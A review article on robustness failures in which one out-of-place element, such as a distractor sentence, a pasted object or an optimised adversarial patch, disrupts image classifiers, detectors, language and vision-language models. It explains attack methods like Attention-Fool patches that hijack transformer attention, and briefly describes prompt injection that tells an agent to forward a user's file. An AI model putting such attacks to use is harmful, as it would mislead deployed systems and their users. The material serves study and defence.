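# When One Out-of-Place Element Disrupts a Model's Reading of the Whole Input

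## What counts as a failure caused by one element

Machine-learning models sometimes get an input right, then get it wrong when one thing that should make no difference is added, such as a stray object in a photograph, an irrelevant sentence in a question or a pop-up window on a screen. Researchers have recorded this in image classifiers, language models, software agents that operate computers, and robots. The failures vary widely in how severe they are, how they happen and how well researchers have measured them.

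In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a Wikipedia paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks and asked which of them was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The BiDAF ensemble, a strong neural system of the time, correctly answered John Elway. They then added one sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The system now answered Jeff Dean, even though the new sentence was about a different man, a different number and an invented game, and the sentence giving Elway's age was unchanged.

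A failure belongs to this family when it meets three conditions. The first is that the two inputs being compared differ by one added element. *perturber* (2026), a software service with 68 named text changes for robustness tests, makes its changes one at a time because if two things change together, nobody can tell which caused the failure.

The correct answer must also stay the same. An incongruous element is one that meets this condition and has no place in the scene or task. In text or on a screen, it is usually called a distractor. Researchers need to check that the answer is unchanged. Jia and Liang read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found one in which the added sentence could pass as a real answer to the question, because their procedure had swapped "Muslim" for "Islamic". *perturber* tests each change for preserved meaning, and the test exposed two defects in its code.

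Finally, the damage has to reach beyond the element itself. When an object is pasted into a photograph, the effect is non-local if an object detector then misses objects that the pasted one does not overlap, or changes their labels. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) found this in *The Elephant in the Room* when they pasted an elephant into a living-room photograph. It would not be odd for the detector to miss a cup that the pasted object covers. A whole-input failure occurs when one element spoils the overall answer, as in the Elway case, or the handling of many other parts of the input.

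### How one part of an input affects another

A convolutional network computes each value in a layer from a small window of the layer below, often 3×3. With windows of that size, a first-layer value depends on 3×3 pixels. A second-layer value depends on 3×3 first-layer values, which together cover 5×5 pixels, and a third-layer value depends on 7×7 pixels, the example given in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). This region is the value's receptive field, and pixels outside it cannot influence the value. For n layers of k×k windows that move one position at a time, the receptive field is a square with sides of n(k − 1) + 1 pixels.

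Stacking layers widens the receptive field only linearly. Subsampling multiplies it. Keeping every second position, for instance, makes each later window span twice the distance in the original image. But Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that pixels inside the field do not count equally. With three layers along a single line of pixels, the seven pixels in the field connect to the output by 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. In deep stacks, influence falls away from the centre like a bell curve. The region with real influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers, so it makes up a shrinking share of the theoretical field, though training enlarges it. A distant object can therefore disturb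 a convolutional network's reading of another object, but the design favours nearby ones.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models, have no such preference built into the basic operation. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens: words or word fragments in text, small square tiles in an image. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and moves information between tokens by attention, for which Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, give the standard formula:

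softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, and they hold the query, key and value vectors that the network computes for each token. A token uses its query to score other tokens by their keys, and its value is the content it passes on. QKᵀ multiplies every query with every key, and a large product means a close match. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key, stops the products from growing with d, which would hamper training. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Each token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by that token's row of attention weights.

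One token can change how much weight all the others receive. Suppose a query gives four tokens a score of 1 each. Softmax assigns each of them a weight of 0.25. If we add a fifth token with a score of 5, it takes about 0.93 of the weight, because softmax exponentiates the scores. The other four drop to about 0.017 each, even though their scores haven't changed. This calculation doesn't depend on the distance between tokens. In most language models, however, a token can draw only on tokens before it, so an added sentence affects only what comes later, including the answer. Transformers run many such computations in parallel, in units called attention heads, and repeat them in each layer, which usually dilutes the effect of any one head. Lovisotto and colleagues nevertheless built image patches that drew nearly every query to a single token, a failure known as attention hijacking.

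### How the element was found

A failure rate means little unless the reader knows where the element came from. Some elements occur in ordinary use. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces several of these, including video subtitles, an accidental click and a lost network connection. Other elements are ordinary things that an experimenter puts in a random place. An experimenter can also search for a harmful element by trying many candidates and keeping whichever one damages the model's answers most. The most powerful method is optimisation with access to the model's internals (white-box access). The experimenter computes how each pixel in a small region should change to raise the model's error, adjusts the pixels slightly, and repeats the process, sometimes thousands of times, to produce an adversarial patch.

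Jia and Liang compared milder and harsher methods on the same four systems, scoring answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The systems averaged 75.7 on clean paragraphs and about 43 when one human-approved sentence, picked at random, was added. The average fell to 31.3 when they tried up to five such sentences and kept the most damaging one, and to 6.7 when a search assembled ten words one by one without regard for grammar. The ten-word strings were also tailored to the system being attacked. Those that cut one Match-LSTM system to 7.6 left a BiDAF system at 57.1.

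Counting only the worst of several tries produces errors by itself, because each try is another chance to slip. People who answered the same questions lost 3.4 points with one random sentence added and 13.1 when only the worst of five tries counted. In most of the cases that went wrong, their answer did not come from the added sentence.

Random placement estimates an average over possible elements, while search and optimisation look for the worst one. If one element in a thousand breaks a given input, random trials will show a failure rate of 0.1%, but a search through 5,000 random candidates will find a breaking element more than 99% of the time. The two methods can even rank a pair of models in opposite orders, so choosing the more robust model requires knowing which kind of element to expect. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained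 a small vision transformer and a convolutional network of similar size in the same way, then tested them on images both had classified correctly. With 32 of the 196 image tiles randomly corrupted by effects such as noise and blur, the transformer failed on 1.8% of images and the convolutional network on 3.7%. With a single optimised tile, the transformer failed on 61.5% and the convolutional network on 30.6%.

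How often elements from ordinary use appear is also unknown. A window that ruins half the tasks it appears in is a minor nuisance if it appears only once a year.

### Elements that carry instructions

Text on a web page or in an email can also contain a command meant for the model, such as one to drop the user's request and forward a file. This is prompt injection, a separate problem. An agent that obeys has read the text correctly but wrongly treats a stranger's words as an order from its user. A model that answers "Jeff Dean" has received no order and has failed to separate relevant from irrelevant material. A fix for one problem may not help with the other. Sun and colleagues draw a similar line for computer agents. Their disturbances change the computer's state, what the agent sees, or what its actions lead to, but not the task, and they leave malicious instructions and injection to other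 benchmarks. Some elements, such as a pop-up with a button marked "Continue", are borderline cases.

Even a harmless instruction differs from text that contains no instruction, because it gives the model an extra task, and that task can lower accuracy. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) kept each problem and its answer the same, and separately tested the effects of adding problems for the model to ignore and adding a task for it to do. When five open models also had to count keywords, their average accuracy on maths problems fell from 88.3% to 82.2%.

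### Measuring the effect

The basic design is a paired comparison, in which the experimenter runs the same items with and without the element so that the items' difficulty cancels out. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote an irrelevant passage for each of 60 graduate microeconomics problems and ran both versions five times on 38 models. Accuracy was 58.7% without the passage and 12.3 percentage points lower with it, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. This average understates the effect on problems a model can solve, because accuracy cannot fall on a problem the model never solves. Excluding those model-problem pairs raised the estimated loss from about 12.6 points to 17.1 among the responses Akimitsu used for that comparison.

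Repeated runs help estimate chance error. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates two sources of this error. A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and another equally good set of questions might have given a different score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing only the overall scores of two models near 50% accuracy can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing their results question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to comparing one model's results on two versions of a test.

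A model's results can vary between identical runs even at temperature 0, its most predictable setting. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Chen, Qian and colleagues ran 150 tool-calling tasks ten times on three commercially hosted models, and between 0.7% and 2.7% of tasks changed result at least once. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.5% and 81.7% under two equivalent wordings, but the published figures imply that 20 of 750 matched runs had different results, 11 in one direction and 9 in the other. An experimenter who counted only the tasks that went from passing to failing would have blamed the rewording for failures, even though it had almost no net effect. Experimenters need to count changes in both directions and compare them with the changes that a neutral edit produces.

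That neutral change is usually a filler, meaning text of the same length in the same place with nothing distracting in it. It separates the effect of this element from the effect of adding anything at all. Length can matter. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports drops of up to 17% and 20% for two small open models after the insertion of 30,000 tokens of blank space. But blank space is a poor filler. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a multiple-choice knowledge test and measured 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with neutral text up to 4,096 tokens and 36.0% with whitespace up to the same length. The whitespace effect was absent at 2,048 tokens. Masking the filler, which keeps the tokens' positions but stops the model from attending to them, also lowered accuracy. At 32,000 tokens, retrieval accuracy was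 96% to 99% with the filler visible and 48% to 54% with it masked. Plain, readable, neutral text therefore looks like the safest choice.

Akimitsu's experiment has no filler condition, so it doesn't show whether any added text of the same length would have done some of the damage. Length is an unlikely cause, because the passages add a median of only 37 words. Other work suggests that content matters a good deal. When Gupta and colleagues kept the number of distractors fixed but made them more like the target problem, accuracy fell on maths and analogy tasks. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), distractors closer to the question lowered accuracy and lengthened the models' reasoning, but longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning.

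Finally, reporting only the relative increase in errors can mislead. If a model gets 1 question in 100 wrong, and 3 in 100 once the element is added, its errors have tripled, but its accuracy has fallen only from 99% to 97%. A model that goes from 20 errors in 100 to 60 has also tripled its errors, but its accuracy has fallen by 40 points. Claims about how many times errors multiplied, like the usual one about adding a sentence about cats to maths questions, need to include the starting error rate.

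The same loss can also look large or small depending on the model's original success rate. When Sun and colleagues laid subtitles over the screen, the share of tasks completed fell from 5.4% to 3.7% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and from 24.2% to 22.8% for the specialised agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Each lost around a point and a half, or five or six tasks out of 369, but that was 32% of GPT-4o's successes and 6% of UI-TARS's. Differences this small could be due to chance. On a test of 200 questions, a rise in errors from 1% to 3% is four extra mistakes. The least steady model in Chen and colleagues' audit changed its result on 2.7% of tasks over ten identical runs, which would be about five questions in 200.

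## An elephant pasted into a living room

An object detector takes a photograph and returns a list of boxes, each with a category such as "chair" and a confidence score. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested how that list changes when a foreign object is added to the picture. They used COCO, a public collection of photographs of everyday scenes with outlines and labels for objects in 80 categories. They picked two photographs at random, cut an object out of one along its outline, and pasted it into the other, a procedure they call object transplanting. They then moved the object across the picture in steps of ten pixels, keeping it entirely inside the frame, and ran the detector at each position. A typical pair of photographs gave about a thousand test images.

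The five detectors tested were all convolutional networks trained on COCO. Their mean average precision, the standard measure of detection quality, ranged from 21 to 43 out of 100. The highest-scoring detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, was among the best available in 2018.

### What the detectors got wrong

In the living-room photograph, the strongest detector found the elephant at some positions and missed it at others, and its confidence changed sharply as the elephant moved. At one position it labelled the elephant a chair. Its detections of objects that the elephant did not touch also changed. It missed a cup and a book at several positions, and at one position it relabelled a chair as a couch.

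Randomly chosen pairs of photographs produced similar errors. With a keyboard pasted into a picture of hot dogs, the same detector labelled one partly covered hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard in other positions, it reported a couch under the table or labelled a hot dog as a teddy bear. In a small side test, Google's online text reader read a sign as "dog bi" with the keyboard in one place and "La Cop" with it in another, though both places were far from the sign.

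The published pictures show some of the worst cases. Rosenfeld and colleagues ranked the positions by how many new categories appeared in the detector's list, and chose the pictures from that ranking.

### How often it happened

To measure frequency, they took 29 images, moved the pasted object in steps of five pixels, and scored how well the original list of detections survived at each position. They paired each original box with a box of the same category in the new list, choosing the pairs that gave the greatest total overlap. An overlap of 1 means that two boxes coincide exactly. The score is:

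total overlap of the paired boxes / max(new detections − 1, original detections)

The subtraction allows for the pasted object, which should add one box. Suppose a detector originally finds four objects. After the paste, it finds three of them in exactly the same places, misses the fourth, and finds the elephant. The total overlap is 3. The divisor is the larger of the new count minus one (4 − 1 = 3) and the original count (4), so the score is 3/4, or 0.75.

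A position counts as affected if its score is below a chosen threshold. The example above would count at a threshold of 0.95 but not at 0.5. At 0.99, a position can count merely because some boxes have shifted slightly. These are the average percentages of positions affected:

| Positions included | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
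| All positions, ignoring changes of category | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| No original object more than 20% covered | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| No original object covered at all | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

Most of the damage comes from the pasted object covering other objects. At the 0.5 threshold, it affected 20.6% of all positions, but only 4.5% of those where it covered nothing. Since the bottom row leaves out many positions, remote effects can account for at most about 22% of the affected positions at that threshold, and at most about 30% at 0.99. The test for covering compares rectangles, so an elephant whose rectangle clips the corner of a cup's rectangle counts as covering the cup, even if every pixel of the cup is still visible.

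The 4.5% is hard to interpret more precisely, partly because the paper describes the threshold in two ways. The text applies it to the score for the whole picture, so at 0.5 a position counts only if about half of the original detections have disappeared or moved. The caption of the results table instead describes it as the minimum overlap for two boxes to match, which would mean that losing a single object always counts. The table also doesn't break down the results by detector, and 29 images is a small sample, even with many positions tested in each. There is also no neutral comparison, such as a plain grey shape or an object that suits the room.

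Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* brought the study to a wide audience but left out these proportions. It described the elephant's "mere presence" as enough to make the system "forget itself", and said that errors occurred even when the elephant was far from the affected objects. That did happen at some positions, but at most positions where the pasted object covered nothing, the other detections changed little. The article also described a hypothetical car that fails to see a pedestrian because it passed a turkey a second earlier. The experiment does not support this, because the detectors kept no memory of earlier pictures.

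### The cat labelled as a zebra

Rosenfeld and colleagues favour feature interference as the explanation, meaning that the features a detector uses to classify one object are also affected by other things in the picture. They describe two ways this can happen. The detector takes its features from a rectangle around the object, which usually includes some background or part of a neighbouring object. Each feature also has a receptive field that extends beyond the rectangle.

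They looked for this in a photograph where YOLOv3, a fast detector of the time, had labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. First they set every pixel outside the cat's box to zero. The label was still "zebra", so the pixels inside the box were enough to cause the error. They then also zeroed the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, and the label changed to "cat", which showed that those pixels had been causing the error. Finally, they put random noise outside the box, and the label became "dog".

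The change from "zebra" to "cat" is good evidence of interference from nearby pixels, within the object's box. The evidence for interference from a distance is the change to "dog", which was caused by random noise around a cat on a blank background, a setup unlike anything in the elephant experiment. The test also used only one photograph and one detector. It shows that pixels outside an object's box can change its label, but not that they made the cup and the book disappear. Rosenfeld and colleagues nevertheless believe that interference is behind most of what they saw, and they treat occlusion and context as special cases of it.

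### Other explanations

Cutting an object out along its outline leaves a hard edge that a camera would not produce, and such edges might cause errors in a network that was not trained on them. The 2018 study did not test this. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) come closer to testing it in *ContextShift*, where they used five detectors, including recent designs such as YOLO26 and RF-DETR. When they cut out an object and moved it elsewhere in its own photograph, the detectors kept 94% of their average precision for the moved objects. Putting objects on a new background hurt detection more, and the pattern was the same with other ways of blending in the edges.

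They found a similar pattern in unedited photographs. They ranked 36,335 pairs of object and scene by how often the two occur together, relative to chance. In the most unusual fifth, average precision was 23% to 35% lower than in the middle fifth. Hard edges can't explain this drop, though objects in unusual places may also be smaller or harder to see for other reasons. These results concern whether a detector finds the out-of-place object. Whether a hard edge disturbs the detection of other objects remains untested.

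Pooling is another possible explanation. A pooling layer replaces each small window of values with a single number, often the largest. When an object moves by a few pixels, its parts fall into different windows, and the output can change abruptly. This could well explain why the model detected the elephant in some positions but not others. It is a weaker explanation for the cup, which did not move.

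A detector may also have learned which objects appear together. If elephants and books never share a photograph in the training data, evidence for one might count against the other. But errors can occur without adding a new category to the scene. Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object to another place in its own photograph, where every category was already present, and still saw errors in four randomly chosen pictures. Even so, the errors look like learned associations. A cow's foot near a television was labeled a "remote", and the base of a plant near a person's hand was labeled a handbag or a cup.

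*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that surroundings affect labels. The researchers asked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, to name the object in a given region. When the object suited the scene poorly, the models named it better as the researchers added more noise to the rest of the picture. Some of the gain could simply be because the noise also makes the object stand out.

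The last explanation concerns a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for each object. The procedure keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any others that overlap it by more than a set amount, then repeats this with the remaining boxes. A pasted object could start a chain reaction. Suppose box A normally deletes box B, and B overlaps a lower-scoring box C that does not touch A. If the elephant hides the object in A, that box disappears and B survives. B then deletes C, so the detector loses the object in C even though the elephant is nowhere near it.

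This chain starts with a covered object, so it cannot explain the 4.5% of positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections. Even there, an oversized box around the elephant could delete a neighbour's box directly during non-maximum suppression. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not rerun the detectors without that step, which would have shown whether it caused the remote effects. Three of the five detectors tested by Zlotnikov and colleagues belong to the DETR family, which normally does not use non-maximum suppression, and these also missed more objects on changed backgrounds. Some effects of context therefore arise without it. The 2018 experiments rule out covering as the only cause of the remote effects but do not separate the remaining explanations.

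### Out-of-place objects in newer models

Newer detectors and vision-language models still have trouble recognising an object in the wrong setting. There is less evidence on whether such an object disrupts a model's reading of the rest of the image, and where researchers have measured this, the average loss is usually a few percentage points. In the 2018 measurement, researchers slid an object across a picture and checked the objects it did not touch. None of the later tests described here repeats this.

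The largest effects on detectors come from Zlotnikov and colleagues' tests on photographs with one labelled object. When they replaced the background with another natural scene, missed objects rose by 90% to 227% and false detections fell by 33% to 61%, relative to each detector's starting count. Average precision fell by 7% to 22%.

The detectors often proposed no box for the object, rather than a box with low confidence. On the least compatible backgrounds, the share of objects with at least one box in roughly the right place fell by 22.5%, while confidence in the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Incompatibility doesn't fully explain the missing boxes, because the share also fell by 9.9% on the most compatible backgrounds, compared with 3.6% on moderately compatible ones. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about familiar settings, such as the lighting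 and the object's size, and that a pasted object fails to meet them.

Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) report low detection rates in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* for objects that an image generator had painted into COCO scenes, mostly in unsuitable places. YOLOv8x found 67.9% of them and the newer YOLOv11x only 50.9%. However, some of the objects were badly drawn, and the paper gives no separate figure for objects that suited their scenes, so the low rates could be due to the drawing rather than the setting.

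Merlo and colleagues' experiment controls for this problem. When their generator replaced an object with another of the same kind, such as one laptop with another, the models still named about 80% correctly, as they did in the original photographs, so editing alone did not noticeably lower accuracy. Accuracy was about 50% for new kinds of object that suited the scene well and about 40% for those that suited it poorly. Most of the fall seems to come from asking about a different kind of object, and only about ten points from the poor fit.

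*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) uses unedited COCO photographs and asks about unexpected objects in them. In one example, GPT-5 recognised a computer mouse in an office but denied that there was a train in the picture. Half of the 2,000 questions are about objects that are present but unexpected, like the train, and half are about objects that the scene suggests but does not contain. GPT-5 scored 78.6 out of 100, and the best of the 18 vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.6. The questions are deliberately hard, and many of the objects are small. But GPT-5 also found only 84% of the large objects here, compared with 94% in a standard test, so size does not fully explain the errors.

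These studies examine how a scene affects an odd object. In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) test how an odd object affects the reading of a scene, using a small-scale version of the elephant experiment. They pasted an unrelated icon, 40 pixels square, into a random corner of each picture, where it covered nothing relevant to the question. The icons lowered the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning from 62.8% to 58.9%.

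An added element can lower accuracy more when it is chosen for its meaning. For *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), Sun, Zhan and colleagues used an image generator to add one irrelevant but meaningful element to each of 506 pictures, and had people check that the right answer had not changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1% and GPT-4o's from 76.7% to 69.2%. Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 1.2 points, or six questions, while its "thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering, lost 4.0. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points, and five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. GPT-5 mentioned the added element in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones, which suggests that the element often misled the model's reasoning. Some of the elements were designed to suggest a plausible wrong answer, so they are closer to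 Jia and Liang's sentence about Jeff Dean than to a random elephant.

*Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, tests visual distraction by supplying an irrelevant image separately rather than pasting one into the original. On science questions, GPT-4o lost 0.5 points when the unrelated image was the only one and 2.1 when it accompanied a relevant one. Irrelevant text generally did more harm. Several models improved with the extra image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 6.6 points. The image could hardly have helped with the answer, so some of the differences must have another cause.

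*Back to the Question* (2026) proposes a mechanism for interference between separate images. Extra images lowered the accuracy of three open models even when the models correctly identified which image the question was about. The researchers blocked connections inside one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, and traced part of the drop to the middle layers, where information from the irrelevant images passes into the question's tokens. This is a kind of feature interference, but it occurs through attention rather than overlapping receptive fields.

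### Taking a second look

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested a remedy based on selective tuning, a theory of vision that Tsotsos had been developing since the 1990s. After a first pass through the network, the strongest signal travels back down the layers and weakens the locations and features that do not belong to the object of interest. A second pass then processes the object with less interference from its surroundings. Tsotsos told Quanta Magazine that by the top of an ordinary network "you have everything connected to everything", and most networks have no way to go back and find where an error came in. The 2018 study did not build or test such a system.

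Vision-language models can now look again, in a looser sense, by returning their attention to the picture while writing out their reasoning. Kang and colleagues found that these returns were more regular in correct answers, and that blocking attention to the picture at those moments did more harm than blocking it at others. They then changed the training so that steps that returned to the picture received more of the credit for a right answer. This raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 62.8% to 66.6%. The icon in the corner still lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, to 63.2%, compared with a drop of 3.9 points under the standard training. About 15% of the remaining errors came from questions with a striking but irrelevant object, where the model sometimes looked again at the wrong thing.

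Telling a model to ignore irrelevant material is easier but unreliable. When Liu and colleagues added such an instruction, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL's score with an unrelated image present rose from 63.3% to 73.8%. The image alone had not lowered its score, so the instruction must have helped in some other way. The 7-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower with the instruction.

Training on examples of the problem has worked better. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector with about 11,000 edited photographs added to the usual COCO set, and it missed 9% to 21% fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the kind of edit. Li and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 79.6 to 82.8 with only 600 training questions. In *Back to the Question*, the training rewarded a model for giving the same answers with and without the irrelevant images. Its accuracy with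 five such images rose by an average of 16 points across five benchmarks, and it did as well as before on single images. Although the training did not directly constrain attention, the question's tokens in the middle layers attended less to the irrelevant images.

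## A small patch that draws a vision transformer's attention

Unlike the pasted elephant, an adversarial patch is optimised to cause errors. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues made a patch that could be placed beside almost any object to make an image classifier misread the picture. They did not need to know the lighting, the camera angle or what else was in the scene. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) reports that such a patch can fool ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, by covering about 10% of the image. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) reports that LaVAN, a 2018 method, needed to cover as little as 2% and kept the patch off the main object.

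Vision transformers gave attackers a new way to attack image models, because a single attention layer can spread a patch's effect across the whole image. Lovisotto and colleagues exploited this with Attention-Fool, a method for creating patches that draw the model's attention.

### How one key can match nearly every query

A token gives most weight to the tokens whose keys best match its query. Lovisotto and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of trained models and often found two separate clusters, one of queries and one of keys. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving one key in that direction raises its score with nearly every query. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving a key towards some queries would move it away from others.

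They examined what makes this easy in a simplified attention head. Each token is a list of d random numbers with mean μ and variance 1. The head multiplies the list by −w to get the token's query and by w to get its key, which puts the two clusters on opposite sides of zero. The attacker can change each number in one token by at most ε, and wins if at least 95% of the queries give that token a weight of 0.99 or more. When μ is positive, a strong attack is to subtract ε from every number in the token. Its score with a given query then rises by

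w²ε(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d)/√d

where x₁ to x_d are the numbers in the token that is asking. They add up to about μd, so the typical rise is w²εμ√d. The attack therefore gets easier with larger weights, longer lists and inputs further from zero, which is also what the simulations showed. If μ is zero, the sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and the same change raises the score with about half the queries and lowers it with the rest.

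Trained transformers tend to meet all three conditions. Their queries and keys are long, and the normalisation layers before attention add learned offsets that push the inputs away from zero. Training also enlarges the weights. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the combined query and key weights can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training. But large weights don't reliably show which model will fail. DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but was trained differently, has a factor of 175 and was harder to attack.

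Softmax then turns a lead in score into a much larger lead in weight. ViT-B cuts an image of 224×224 pixels into 196 tiles and adds a class token, which gathers evidence from the tiles and supplies the final answer. If all 197 tokens have equal scores, each gets 0.5% of the weight. If one token leads the others by 5, its share is

e⁵/(e⁵ + 196) ≈ 148/344 ≈ 0.43

With a lead of 10, the patch's token gets about 99% of the attention and the other 196 tokens split the remaining 1%, so almost none of their information passes through that head. Cutting the image into more tiles barely helps, because a lead of 10 among 577 tokens still gives the patch's token 97%.

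Ordinary patch attacks make little use of this. The gradient they follow, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the model's error, can run through the attention weights or through the values. In the early layers of the models tested, the gradient through the weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values, because a weight already close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to a small change in score. The optimisation therefore mainly changes what the patch's token passes on and does little to change how much weight the token gets.

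Attention-Fool adds an objective that raises the attention scores between the queries and the patch's key, using the scores before softmax, where the gradient does not fade. The objective covers all heads and layers, with more weight on those where the scores are already high. One version includes every query, and another includes only the class token's query. The method depends on first rescaling the queries and keys so that heads are comparable. Without this step, ViT-B kept an accuracy of about 80% under attack.

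### What the patches did to accuracy

Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They optimised a patch for each photograph and put it in the top left corner, where it filled exactly one tile, or 0.5% of the image. An ordinary attack of 250 steps cut ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 13.5%. Adding the class-token objective cut it to 2.6%.

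They then strengthened the optimiser with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. These are the accuracies, in per cent, under the stronger attack:

| Model | No patch | Ordinary patch | With attention objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6 | 49.0 | not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
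| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

Momentum alone lowered ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1%, so most of the damage did not require an objective aimed at attention. The objective made the largest difference on ViT-B with bigger images, where the patch covered only 0.17% of the picture. It made almost no difference on DeiT-B with bigger images, and the version that counts every query left standard DeiT-B slightly more accurate than the ordinary patch did. The objective also did not help consistently when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. With momentum, adding it raised the share of images that ViT-B gave the chosen label from 42.7% to 43.6%.

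Placing the patch in the corner also makes ResNet50 look more robust than it is. Moving the patch to the centre lowered ResNet50's accuracy under the ordinary attack from 49.0% to 31.1%, while the transformers' results changed much less. This fits with central pixels having more influence in a convolutional network.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) independently tried a similar idea in *Patch-Fool*. They picked the tile that received the most attention in the fifth layer and rewarded the patch for drawing more. On DeiT-B, the attack reduced accuracy to 22.1% without this reward. Adding the reward directly to the usual objective made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.5%. The gradients of the two objectives could conflict, and only after the researchers removed the conflicting part did the reward help, lowering accuracy slightly to 19.0%.

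DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer, showed the clearest effect of attention. Each token is one position in the convolutional network's output, and an image has at least 625 of them. Lovisotto and colleagues targeted a single key in the transformer's first layer, using a patch that covered less than 0.64% of the image. On 100 COCO images, the version of DETR with a ResNet101 front end had a mean average precision of 54.41 without a patch and 31.76 with an ordinary one. A patch optimised only to draw attention reduced it to 2.05.

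The score excludes boxes with more than half their area under the patch, so it reflects objects elsewhere in the picture. Nearly all of those objects disappeared from the detector's output, a much larger whole-input failure than in the elephant experiment. Other versions of DETR were less fragile. With a ResNet50 front end, the attention-only patch lowered precision from 53.00 to 29.52, and at the smallest patch size it did no better than an ordinary patch.

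### What the attacker needs

These experiments assume full access to the model's internals. An attacker who can only submit images and see the results has a harder task but can still reduce accuracy. In the same tests, a random search for harmful patches cut ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 49.8% and ResNet50's from 80.6% to 70.8%.

The patches also have to stay exactly where the attacker optimised them. Gu and colleagues' single-tile patches fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images, but on only about 0.3% after a one-pixel shift. A vision transformer divides the image into a fixed grid of tiles and applies a separate weight to each pixel position in a tile. A one-pixel shift therefore pairs each pixel with the weight meant for its neighbour and pushes one edge of the patch into the next tile. Moving a patch by a whole tile keeps it aligned with the grid, but patches moved this way fooled DeiT-small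 on only about 8% of images and the smaller DeiT-tiny on about 29%. Patches for ResNet50 were just as fragile, so the problem is not specific to transformers.

A patch that is misaligned with the model's tiles can still work if it is optimised in that position. Gu and colleagues optimised patches that straddled several tiles, and these fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images. However, a patch made for one image rarely worked on another, with a success rate of about 2% on DeiT-small.

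Shao removed both restrictions by training a small network to produce a patch that works at random positions on many images, but the patch had to be large. A patch of 80×80 pixels, about 13% of the image, made ViT-B give a chosen wrong label 97.1% of the time. The rate fell to 69.6% at 64×64 pixels and 6.7% at 48×48. Shao also printed patches, photographed them beside real objects with a phone, and reports that they still worked. There is good evidence that tiny patches work when tuned to one image and that large patches work almost anywhere, but not that a tiny patch can work across many images and positions.

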